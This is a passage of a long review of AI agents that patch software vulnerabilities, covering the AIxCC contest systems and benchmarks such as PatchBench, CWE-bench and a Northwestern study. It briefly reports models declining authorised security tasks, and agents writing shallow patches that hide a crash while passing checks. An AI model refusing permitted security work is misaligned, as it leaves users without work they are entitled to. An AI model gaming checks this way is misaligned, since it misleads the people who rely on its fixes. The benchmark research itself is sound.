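| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 4 | 3 (75%) |
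| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Without the penalty, Theori would have scored 16.3 more points, finished second and won another $1.5 million in prize money. The scoring guide also treats redundant patches as inaccurate, so a low accuracy rate doesn't always mean bad patches. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system could submit up to five patches for one vulnerability. Normally only one of the five could score, so an accuracy of 23% isn't surprising.

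The final scores also depended heavily on which systems kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck nearly stopped scoring partway through, probably because one Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. *SoK* estimates that a system using only basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three.

### How Atlantis and Buttercup wrote patches

Kim and colleagues built the patching part of Atlantis, the winning system. It used six AI agents that the team built and two existing coding agents, so that work could continue if one agent failed. When a new crash arrived, Atlantis first reran it against its existing patches. If a patch stopped the crash, Atlantis treated the crash as a duplicate. This saved time, but if a shallow patch happened to stop a crash caused by a second flaw, Atlantis would not have investigated that flaw.

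For a new flaw, the agents took turns until one produced a patch that built, stopped the crash and passed the available tests. Atlantis then replayed the other crashes it had collected. If the new patch also stopped every crash that an older patch had stopped, it replaced the older one.

Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed, so the order of its agents mattered. During development, Team Atlanta noticed that some agents quickly wrote patches that deleted a function or made it return early, which could pass if the project had few tests. The team therefore gave the first turns to agents that had more often written correct patches. It also decided not to submit patches for flaws that Atlantis couldn't trigger. Theori did submit some such patches, and three were correct.

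Buttercup, built by the security company Trail of Bits, divided patching among four agents. One looked for the root cause, one chose a repair strategy, one wrote the patch, and one studied failed attempts and suggested corrections. Buttercup tested patches on up to 15 triggering inputs per sanitizer. Its designers avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they thought mid-priced ones could handle small, well-defined tasks. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 for about $40,000. Atlantis patched 31 for about $103,000.

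Shellphish's system also filtered its patches by fuzzing each patched program for five minutes. All 11 of its counted patches were accurate, although *SoK* suggests this may partly reflect which flaws it patched.

### Patches that passed every automatic check and were still wrong

Shen and colleagues write in their paper on PatchBench that Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pass all automatic validation, yet 16% to 38% of their patches are semantically incorrect. They cite *SoK* for this range, but the two percentages measure different things.

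Atlantis's 16% error rate in the contest represents 6 of its 37 counted patches. *SoK* calls these patches semantically incorrect. But the contest could also mark a patch inaccurate because it was redundant or failed to stop another team's PoC, so some of the six may have failed an automatic check.

The 38% comes from a separate experiment on the same 63 planted flaws. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For each flaw, they gave it a triggering input and a crash report, and allowed it up to three attempts in each of three runs. Of the 53 resulting patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, two experts judged 33 correct and 20 incorrect. The researchers pooled the three runs, so a single run would probably have fixed fewer flaws. A simpler agent taken from Atlantis did slightly worse, with 26 of 57 patches incorrect (46%).

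The experts counted a patch as incorrect if it passed the automatic checks but had a fault that only manual review revealed. Some patches were incomplete. For example, the networking library Mongoose keeps a combined copy of its code in one large file. The crash reports pointed to the separate source files, so the agents patched only those and left the combined copy vulnerable. Other patches caused regressions. One stopped a crash in the image library libavif but gave the edges of images the wrong colours. Another, for systemd, which manages services on Linux, removed an instruction that frees memory, which caused a memory leak.

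Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. The team ran ten combinations of agent software and model once on each of the 63 flaws and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination.

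The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches in total and sorted them by fault. Some patches had more than one.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | a new check makes a function return early and skip later steps |
| Treats the symptom instead of the root cause | 38 | a bigger buffer hides a miscalculated size |
| Guard is too weak or a check is missing | 28 | a size limit still allows huge requests for memory |
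| Uses the wrong function or type | 15 | the program trusts the length that a network packet claims to have |
| Uses the wrong kind of protection | 15 | the program still allows some JNDI lookups |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | – |

The JNDI example comes from a planted variation on the Log4j flaw. Many agents restricted lookups to certain protocols. The reviewers counted this as wrong because they thought the correct fix was to disable JNDI lookups entirely. Log4j's maintainers had also restricted lookups at first, in version 2.15.0. The models' training data probably included accounts of how that fix failed, yet many agents repeated it.

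Members of the winning team made the judgements, and they might have had an interest in finding fault with other companies' agents. But their own simpler agent did worse than Claude Code in the first experiment, which makes serious bias less likely. They also had a second person check 456 of the 630 results in the 2026 experiment.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted flaws are useful for testing because the organisers know where they are and can prepare inputs and a correct patch in advance. They can also be unrealistically simple. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer describes the flaws planted in curl as straightforward. The organisers had added basic memory errors to code for invented network protocols, including one called "totallyfineprotocl". Another flaw copied text into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, much like the example in the first section.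 The developer hadn't looked closely at the other projects, where the flaws may have been harder.

A patch is unlikely to cause a regression in a protocol that nobody uses. Some planted flaws were obvious backdoors, and the right fix was to delete them. Real flaws are usually in code that people rely on, so a maintainer has to decide what must keep working.

The contest also covered only flaws that could make a harness crash, so a leak like the invoice example in the first section would not normally qualify. The organisers chose some easy-to-find flaws to test patching and the handling of duplicates. So the 68% doesn't measure the share of real vulnerabilities that these systems could patch.

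The systems also found real flaws in the same projects. DARPA initially counted 18, with patches for 11, all of them in Java code. *SoK* later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12 (48%), compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that results on planted flaws overstate how well the systems patch real ones. Even so, Atlantis's patch for a real flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, was identical to the one its maintainer adopted.

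The contest showed that AI systems could find and patch flaws in large, unfamiliar projects for days without human help. Some patches also fixed more than the flaw behind the reported attack. Shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, contained five planted overflows that repeated one mistake in a single long function. Three systems patched overflows they had never triggered, because they recognised the pattern and corrected it throughout the function. The developers of JScript and Chromium had missed similar repetitions in their own code.

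Flaws without a useful crash report were much harder to patch. Both the contest systems and the agents in the *SoK* experiment failed to fix seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. A program that hangs often leaves little evidence of where the mistake is. A common bad patch was to stop the loop after a set number of steps, which can also cut off a legitimate task that needs more.

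### What happened to the systems

According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, the finalists had to release their systems as open source. DARPA confirms that all seven are now available. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Using the contest systems takes more than downloading their code. Trail of Bits warned that the released version of Buttercup was built for the contest's infrastructure and wasn't very user-friendly. The contest systems could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, while many maintainers need something cheap that runs on one machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech have since built OSS-CRS, a shared platform for running and combining such systems, and Team Atlanta has rebuilt its patching agents for it.

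Team Atlanta also used its 2026 results to test a way of filtering out bad patches. Several agents wrote patches for the same flaw, and another AI agent chose among those that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which ones the human reviewers had approved. On the flaws where at least one agent had written a bad patch, this method nearly always produced more correct fixes than the best single agent, and otherwise tied with it. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. The team thinks a shallow patch is easier to recognise beside a better one, but the method can't help when every candidate is wrong.

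Releasing the systems also allowed independent testing. Shen and colleagues included the top three in PatchBench, where stricter checks rejected many more of the systems' patches.

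## PatchBench: testing a patch on many inputs instead of one

A team at the University of Maryland published PatchBench in September 2026, after an older benchmark, SEC-bench, had become too easy. SEC-bench contains 300 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each one, an agent receives the program's code, a PoC and a sanitizer's crash report, and it succeeds if the PoC no longer causes an error. When SEC-bench came out in 2025, the best agent patched 34% of the flaws. Shen and colleagues gave the same job to OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, for no more than $5 per flaw, and it passed on 97.3% of them.

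The researchers suspected that the agents scored so high because they might be reproducing fixes from their training data or writing shallow patches that a single PoC can't expose. Otherwise, the score could mean that AI agents have nearly mastered patching.

### How closely the patches match the original fixes

The flaws in SEC-bench and the developers' fixes are public, so AI models have probably seen the fixes in training. Copying can be hard to spot. In the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same effect. But it wrote a different error message, added a comment and changed a loop, so the two patches would look quite different in a plain text comparison.

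The researchers therefore designed a similarity score, DiffBLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines four comparisons:

- the changed code, piece by piece (30% of the score)
- the changed code again, with more weight on keywords such as "if" and "while" (30%)
- the structure of the surrounding code, such as its branches and loops (20%)
- the way values pass between the variables that the patch uses (20%)

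The first two comparisons ignore comments and the wording of messages, and they distinguish adding a line from removing it. For example, a patch that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the four comparisons has a total of (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.6), or 0.77.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. To set this threshold, three security researchers judged by eye whether 100 AI patches were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. The team then tested the threshold on another 100 patches. Every patch above it was a match, and only 1.1% of those below it were.

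| Model | Above 0.75, model alone | Above 0.75, model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

In the first column, the model had only the faulty code and the lines immediately around it, and couldn't run anything. In the second, it could explore the whole project and test its patch. Shen and colleagues suspect that access to more of the code helps a model reproduce a fix from its training.

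At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. An agent that can test its work will get more patches right, and correct patches for a missing length check tend to look alike. The score measures resemblance, so it can't distinguish a memorised fix from an obvious one. The researchers accept that they can't trace any patch to a model's training data, which the companies don't publish.

Copied details are stronger evidence of memorisation. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, a blog post from a software security company, describes a benchmark that checks for material an agent couldn't have worked out from the code it was given. Examples include a long comment copied word for word from the official fix and a CVE number that appears nowhere in the task. This method will miss a memorised fix that contains no such detail. Another approach would be to compare flaws fixed before and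 after a model's training data ends. If memorisation explains the resemblance, the resemblance should be much weaker for the newer flaws.

### Patching where the program crashes

When a program crashes, the sanitizer prints a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running and the order in which they called each other. In SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on this trace. The developers' fix was also on the trace for 208 of the 300 flaws (69%), so a patch there isn't necessarily wrong. But for the other 92 flaws, where the developers' fix was off the trace, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on it, and these patches passed the PoC test.

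One of these flaws was in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) describes it as an out-of-bounds read in a function called mrb_get_args, meaning that the program reads memory it shouldn't. The record rates its severity 8.4 out of 10. The program crashes in that function, but the mistake is in a different part of mruby.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. The two must agree on how to pass arguments, which are the values that a program gives to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into a list and puts the list in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out which arrangement to expect.

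In one kind of assignment, two extra values count towards the total, so the compiler should start packing arguments into a list when there are 13 ordinary ones. It set this lower limit correctly, but a later line used 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler left them unpacked, but the virtual machine counted 15 values, so it treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read whatever was in memory there.

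The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The AI agent left the compiler alone and added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the value really was a list. The PoC stopped crashing, but the patch was wrong in two ways:

- The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent protected only one of them. A similar assignment involving an array instead of a string still caused the bad read.
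- If the first argument was itself a list, it passed the new check. The virtual machine then unpacked that list as if it held all the arguments, and the program continued with the wrong values and no error message.

The patch was therefore incomplete, and it also left mruby giving wrong answers to some legitimate programs.

### Building tasks that are harder to shortcut

To make both memorised and shallow fixes less useful, Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, a public collection of past flaws in C and C++ projects. Each comes with a PoC and the developers' fix. They turned these flaws into tasks as follows:

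1. They identified the functions that the developers' fix changed, or that relied on a definition it changed.
2. They ran the PoC and recorded two chains of function calls, one when the program first reached the site of the fix and one when it crashed. They kept a flaw only if the fix was off the crash trace and the two chains had an overlap of at most 0.5.
3. They moved the flaw into newer code. Reversing the developers' fix produces a change that puts the flaw back, and the researchers searched for the newest version of the project in which this change still worked.
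4. They altered the code around the flaw without changing what it did. For example, they renamed variables, rewrote loops, inserted confusing code and moved conditions into new functions. An agent could no longer solve the task by repeating the old fix exactly.
5. They wrote a reference patch by hand, starting from the developers' fix and removing anything unrelated to the flaw. If the official fix didn't address the root cause, they dropped the task.
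6. They kept only projects with a working fuzzer and usable unit tests, which are short tests of individual pieces of code.

The overlap in the second step is the number of functions that appear in both chains divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the program reaches the fix through functions A, B and C, and crashes in a chain of A, B, D and E. The chains share two of five functions, so the overlap is 0.4 and the flaw qualifies.

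The manual review in the fifth step found errors in the source data. For example, ARVO lists one change to Skia, a graphics library, as the fix for a memory overflow, but the change only altered the size of a data type. This made the fuzzing setup interpret the PoC differently, so the PoC no longer caused a crash, but the root cause remained. A benchmark that used this change as its reference would have had the same problem as the Copy Fail study, where the official fix contained an error.

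The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects and covers 16 types of weakness. For the three agents whose patches the researchers scored, the share of patches above the 0.75 threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The drop is consistent with the agents having relied on memorised fixes in SEC-bench, but doesn't prove it. About 40% of the new patches scored 0 because they changed a completely different place from the reference, so the drop also reflects how often agents looked in the wrong place.

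### What a patch has to pass

To test patches on many inputs, Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers on each vulnerable program for ten minutes apiece. One started from the PoC, followed its path through the program and then branched off at different points. The other explored the program more broadly. The first found many more new ways to trigger each flaw, with a median of 33 new PoC variants compared with 4 for the second.

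The researchers then ran the inputs on the vulnerable program and on a copy with the reference patch, and sorted them by whether the sanitizer reported an error:

| Vulnerable program | Program with reference patch | How the benchmark uses the input |
|---|---|---|
| error | no error | to check that a new patch stops the flaw |
| no error | no error | to check that a new patch preserves normal behaviour |
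| either | error | not used |

A new patch must pass four checks:

1. The inputs in the first row, including the original PoC, no longer cause a sanitizer error. The program may either reject them or process them safely.
2. The harmless inputs in the second row don't cause a sanitizer error, which would suggest that the patch has added a new flaw.
3. On those harmless inputs, the program produces the same output as the reference. Depending on the program, the output might be a decoded value, a file or the result of a function.
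4. The program passes every unit test that the reference passes.

To avoid false alarms, the researchers ran the reference three times and discarded any input whose output varied.

PatchBench compares new patches with the reference patch instead of the old program because the old program's output can be wrong, as it was in mruby.

The third row of the table shows a weakness in the benchmark. If the reference patch missed a variant, the benchmark would discard that input, and an agent's patch with the same gap could pass.

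### Eleven agents

Shen and colleagues tested eleven agents: eight general coding agents and three from the AI Cyber Challenge. They switched off web access so the agents couldn't look up the official fixes. The table shows results for the top three agents, the best contest agent, and the average for all eleven.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops every variant tested | Preserves behaviour | Solves the task |
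|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Each agent could spend $5 per task, except Atlantis, which could spend $20 because it runs four groups of agents at once.

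Codex produced patches that stopped the PoC in about 207 of 213 tasks (97.2%), and about 126 of them passed every check (59.2% of all tasks). The other 81 would have counted as successes in a PoC-only test, so about 39% of the patches that seemed to work were wrong. Of the 207 patches, 174 stopped every variant and 33 still crashed on at least one. The remaining 48 failures stopped every variant but failed a check on normal behaviour.

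PoC-only testing can also rank agents wrongly. With the older model GPT-5, OpenHands, an open-source agent, stopped 96.2% of the PoCs and solved 42.3% of the tasks. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it stopped fewer PoCs (77.9%) but solved slightly more tasks (44.1%).

The contest systems did worse than general agents using the same model, partly because of their age. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup solved 42.7% of the tasks and RoboDuck 29.6%. Atlantis, for example, includes an agent that can change only one function per patch, a restriction that helped earlier models but probably limits newer ones. Buttercup also failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of tasks and wrote no patch for them.

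RoboDuck can end a run when its model isn't confident of a fix, which lowers its score but may make its patches more reliable. Its patches stopped only 46.5% of the PoCs, but about 64% of the patches that did so were valid, compared with 61% for Codex. This rate may be higher because RoboDuck finished the easier tasks. Still, a maintainer has to review every patch an agent submits, so an agent that sometimes gives up could be more useful than its score suggests.

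In its own 2026 experiment, Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software, which usually changed the results by only a few patches. PatchBench's results only partly support this. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in Codex and OpenHands, but Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of the tasks in Claude Code and 47.9% in OpenHands.

### Four ways the patches failed

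Shen and colleagues examined the patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check. The most common mistake was to protect only the place where the program had crashed. Codex made this mistake in 41 of its 81 failures. In RDKit, a chemistry library, it enlarged one list just before the list would have overflowed. With other inputs, the same bad values could still reach different lists. This kind of patch also made up slightly more than half of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and of OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

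Other patches removed the overflow but left the program producing the wrong result. Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that could skip an invalid face (one of the flat surfaces that make up a model) without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow, but the loaded model then had a different layout and number of faces from the one the reference produced.

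Some agents deleted the code that caused the crash. This can be the right fix, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the agent removes the second instruction. But in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup deleted the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections. This prevented the overflow but also removed a useful feature.

Less often, the agent added a check that was too strict and rejected valid inputs, like the patch in the buffer example that rejected every name longer than 8 characters. Shen and colleagues think this is less common because agents usually make the opposite mistake and write checks that are too narrow.

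### What comparing outputs adds

The output comparison was the hardest of the three behaviour checks to pass. On average, 75.5% of patches passed it, compared with 79.9% for the unit tests and 95.7% for the sanitizer check on harmless inputs. The agents' patches rarely added a memory error that the sanitizer could detect, but they more often changed the program's output.

Without the output comparison, the average share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher, or about 53%. The comparison rejected 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check. The researchers read all 18 and confirmed that each was wrong.

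Eighteen is a small number, but the result is encouraging because differences from a reference are often hard to interpret. In Wu and colleagues' study, reviewers couldn't decide about most of the differing patches they inspected. PatchBench may have avoided this problem by comparing only final outputs, and only on inputs that caused no error in either the vulnerable program or the reference.

### Spending more per task

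The $5 limit wasn't the main reason that agents failed. Shen and colleagues reran three agents with a $25 limit and checked their patches after every $5 spent. The success rate of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15, about five more tasks, and then stopped improving. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. No agent reached the $25 limit on more than 1.4% of the tasks. In the main experiment, all eleven agents failed on 67 of the 213 tasks.

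One likely reason is that the agents had no direct way to see what was wrong with their patches. They were told to fix the root cause, but the commands for checking a fix only built the program and reran the PoC. Once a patch stopped the PoC, the agent had no sign that it needed to keep working. Giving agents a fuzzer and telling them to look for variants might help more than a larger budget, but the experiment didn't test this.

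### Limits of the benchmark

The researchers reviewed patches that had passed validation by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unfixed. For Codex, that would be about 9 of its 126 successes, and excluding them would lower its score from 59% to about 55%. These patches changed more of the surrounding code than necessary, and none of the test inputs exposed the effects.

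The 59.2% probably underestimates how often Codex would fix an ordinary flaw. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose fix was far from the crash, and at most 31% of the flaws in SEC-bench would meet that condition. They also inserted confusing code, which could make a task harder even for an agent that had never seen the original fix. On a more typical set of C and C++ flaws, the true figure is likely between 59% and the 97% from SEC-bench.

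PatchBench includes only C and C++ programs and only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, so its results provide little evidence about web applications. Wei, Zeng and colleagues' *PatchEval-Verified* (2026) tests agents on 230 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 193 of them, or 84%. This result doesn't show that flaws in those languages are easier to fix, because *PatchEval-Verified* gives agents a description of each vulnerability and doesn't compare outputs the way PatchBench does.

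Wei and colleagues also had trouble with reference patches. Some of their original tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the official one, so they rewrote the tests to check whether the vulnerability was still exploitable. They warn that some official fixes may fail the rewritten tests.

Maintainers can't use all of PatchBench's checks on a new vulnerability, because there is no reference patch yet. They can still fuzz from the PoC and run the project's tests. Shen and colleagues suggest checking normal behaviour by comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one. This would probably detect Buttercup's deletion of a feature from nDPI, but it could wrongly flag a correct fix for mruby.

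### AutoPatchBench, an earlier attempt

Meta released a similar benchmark, AutoPatchBench, in April 2025. It contains 136 flaws, also from ARVO. Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler ones, where the root cause was inside a single function. About 60% of the attempts produced a patch that built and stopped the PoC. Only 5% to 11% also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix.

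The difference was much larger than in PatchBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, had a success rate of 61.1% with PoC-only testing and 5.3% with the full test. That is an inflation factor of about 11.5, compared with 1.83 for PatchBench. The models were weaker, and Meta's patch-writing program required them to assume that the root cause was on the crash trace.

Meta also compared programs differently, by examining their internal values soon after the patched code had run. Shen and colleagues note that this can reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same result in different ways. But a manual check suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the low scores. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and judged only 5 to be correct. In this small sample, Meta's comparison was too lenient, accepting all 5 correct patches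 and 7 of the 39 bad ones.

Meta also noticed that models were more likely to hide a crash without fixing the underlying flaw when they had to keep retrying in the same conversation. It suggested letting a model say it can't fix the flaw, although this might lower the number of successful patches.

### Results for newer models

AI companies have released several stronger models since Shen and colleagues ran their tests. The closest comparison is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which the company updated in November. Its 56 patching tasks require an agent to stop the original PoC and match the maintainers' fix on hidden inputs. The published ranking combines these with 60 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw and write a PoC, so its scores don't measure patching alone.

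Meta's Muse Wonder came first with 80.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.3%. The larger GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%, but this may not reflect its ability to write patches, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure and some models decline security tasks even in an authorised test.

One patching task involved libxml2, a library for reading XML files. A DeepSeek model changed the code that handled the crash, and its patch failed. GPT-5.5 passed by correcting how the parser managed the objects involved. But in OpenSC, software for smart cards, three models passed with small local patches, while the maintainers had made a broader fix in other files. Testing on hidden inputs therefore doesn't always distinguish a local patch from a more thorough one.

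In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of finding and repairing vulnerabilities that the researchers had inserted into real open-source projects. The agents received a description of the system and the threats it faced, but they didn't know what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places needed fixing. The benchmark has 250 tasks in eight programming languages and covers 185 types of weakness. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the program still passes its functional tests.

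| Model | Attempts that passed | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

The first column of results is more relevant to a maintainer, because four attempts are useful only if someone can tell which patch is correct, and a maintainer doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests. Still, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheapest model in the table, solved almost as many tasks in four attempts as Gemini 4 Argon, at about a hundredth of the cost.

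On the C and C++ tasks, 75.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts passed. That is higher than the best score on PatchBench, even though the agent also had to find the flaws. But the models were newer and the tasks were different. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't specifically select flaws whose cause was far from the crash, and their benchmark doesn't compare outputs on a large scale.

CWE-bench's tests did catch the kind of incomplete fix that people write. Collinear AI (2026), the company behind the benchmark, gives an example from the first version, released in September. One program had to revoke access tokens, which let a user in without a password. Three of the four leading agents fixed the paths described in public records of the vulnerability but missed another that the benchmark's creators had added. Chromium's developers made a similar mistake when they fixed one function and missed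 a second with the same problem.

The best score on that first version was 47%. The increase to 67% doesn't measure progress, because the first version had only 100 tasks and the company has since changed the set.

To make the tests fairer, the researchers had panels of AI judges assess patches and then reviewed cases where the judges and the automatic tests disagreed. They added tests to catch incomplete fixes that had passed, and replaced tests that had wrongly required a patch to resemble the reference. The final scores come only from the automatic tests.

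The hardest group of weaknesses in CWE-bench involved trust boundaries and request handling. It includes server-side request forgery, the flaw that took Roundcube's developers four fixes. In this group, the best agent passed 58.3% of its attempts and the average agent passed 44.7%. GPT-6 Astra passed 79.5% on flaws involving cryptography and secrets, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will fix a particular kind of flaw.

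## The Northwestern study: patches judged by the maintainers' own tests

PatchBench needed two fuzzers and a hand-written reference patch for every task. The maintainers' own tests already exist for many past flaws and take less work to use. In their October 2026 paper, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University ran AI-written patches against these tests.

They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, and used only projects that they could build and test in under half an hour.

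| Language | Projects | Bugs | Usual form of the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 10 | 25 | an input file that crashes the program |
| Go | 51 | 62 | a short program that calls the faulty code |
| Rust | 23 | 25 | a short program that calls the faulty code |

Each AI patch went through four stages of grading:

1. The patched project must build.
2. The PoC must not trigger the vulnerability in any of ten runs.
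3. The project's existing tests must pass.
4. The researchers add the maintainers' test, and all the tests must pass again.

The researchers accepted a bug into the dataset only if the maintainers' own fix passed the same four stages. In 734 results, only one patch passed the fourth stage, the maintainers' test, without also passing the second, which checks that the patch stops the PoC.

### PHP's range() function

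PHP, a programming language for websites, has a function called range() that lists the values between two limits. The limits can be numbers, text, or one of each. If one limit is the number 9.9 and the other is the text "0", PHP should read the text as a number and return 9.9, 8.9 and so on, down to 0.9.

PHP handles text and numbers in separate pieces of code, so range() has to choose between them. PHP labels each type of value with a number. The function added the labels of the two limits and treated both as text if the total was high enough. Some mixed pairs also reached that total, so PHP read a number as if it were text and crashed.

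The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check, which sends mixed limits to the code for numbers. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show an AI repair system's patch for the same example. The system left the sum alone and added a check just before PHP reads the text. If either limit isn't text, PHP stops with an error.

| Patch | Stops the crash | Passes the old tests | Result for 9.9 and "0" | Passes the maintainers' test |
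|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' | yes | yes | the list of numbers | yes |
| AI system's | yes | yes | an error | no |

The maintainers' test calls range() with these two limits and compares the result with the exact list that PHP should return. The patches get the same result as each other at every other stage.

The title of the PHP bug report names this same call as a cause of the crash. So an ordinary call was crashing PHP, and the AI patch replaced the crash with an error when the call should have returned a list. The old tests could hardly have caught this, because they passed before the fix and so can't have included a call that crashed.

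Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems wrong for their own example. The AI system's check comes after the faulty sum, so it should affect only calls that PHP would otherwise have mishandled, and for those calls an error is better than a crash.

### Stopping the crash and passing the test

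To compare generations of models, the researchers ran three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Each model received a description of the bug and the commands for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Stopped the PoC but failed maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 97.3% | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
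| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 94.6% | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 94.6% | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

About a third of Opus 4.7's apparent successes (33 of 101) failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests were of very little use in judging the patches. More patches passed them than stopped the PoC, which makes sense because an unpatched program would normally pass them too.

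Le and colleagues write that the models improved much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than on the PoC. Their numbers only partly support this. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of patches that stopped the PoC rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. The claim holds between Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5. It also holds between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7 if improvement is measured by the percentage drop in failures, since failures on the PoC fell by 56% (from 25 to 11) and failures on the maintainers' tests fell by 30% (from 63 to 44).

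The researchers ran each model only once on each bug. With 112 bugs, the margin of error on the 61% is about nine points either way. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.7, so the figure is probably out of date.

### How much the agent is told

The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.0 without giving it the build and test commands, so the agent had to work them out from the project's files.

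| Language | Stopped the PoC, without commands | Stopped the PoC, with commands | Passed maintainers' tests, without | Passed maintainers' tests, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Go and Rust have standard build and test commands, so an agent can guess them. In C and C++, the commands vary by project, and an agent that can't build the project can't try out its patch. The 20-point gain in C and C++ is only five of 25 bugs, but it means the same model could score 72% on one benchmark and 92% on another with the same flaws.

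Another experiment tested whether showing the agent the PoC helps. In Go, where the PoC is a readable program, the number of patches that stopped it rose from 43 to 59 out of 62. But the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30, so most of the improvement was on the PoC the agent had just seen. The researchers had written 37 of the 62 Go PoCs, so some may have been clearer than a typical bug report.

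In C and C++, where the PoC is usually a data file, the agent stopped 23 of 25 PoCs whether or not it was shown the file. Such files may still help an agent, because only two PoCs remained to be stopped and the agent already had a crash report that located the fault.

### Agents that found the official fix

Le and colleagues list nine features of a benchmark that can change its scores without any change in the model. They fall into three groups:

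- **The agent:** whether it gets build and test instructions, and whether it can search the web.
- **The test setup:** file permissions, time limits and hidden software behaviour, and clashes between the agent's tests and the grader's.
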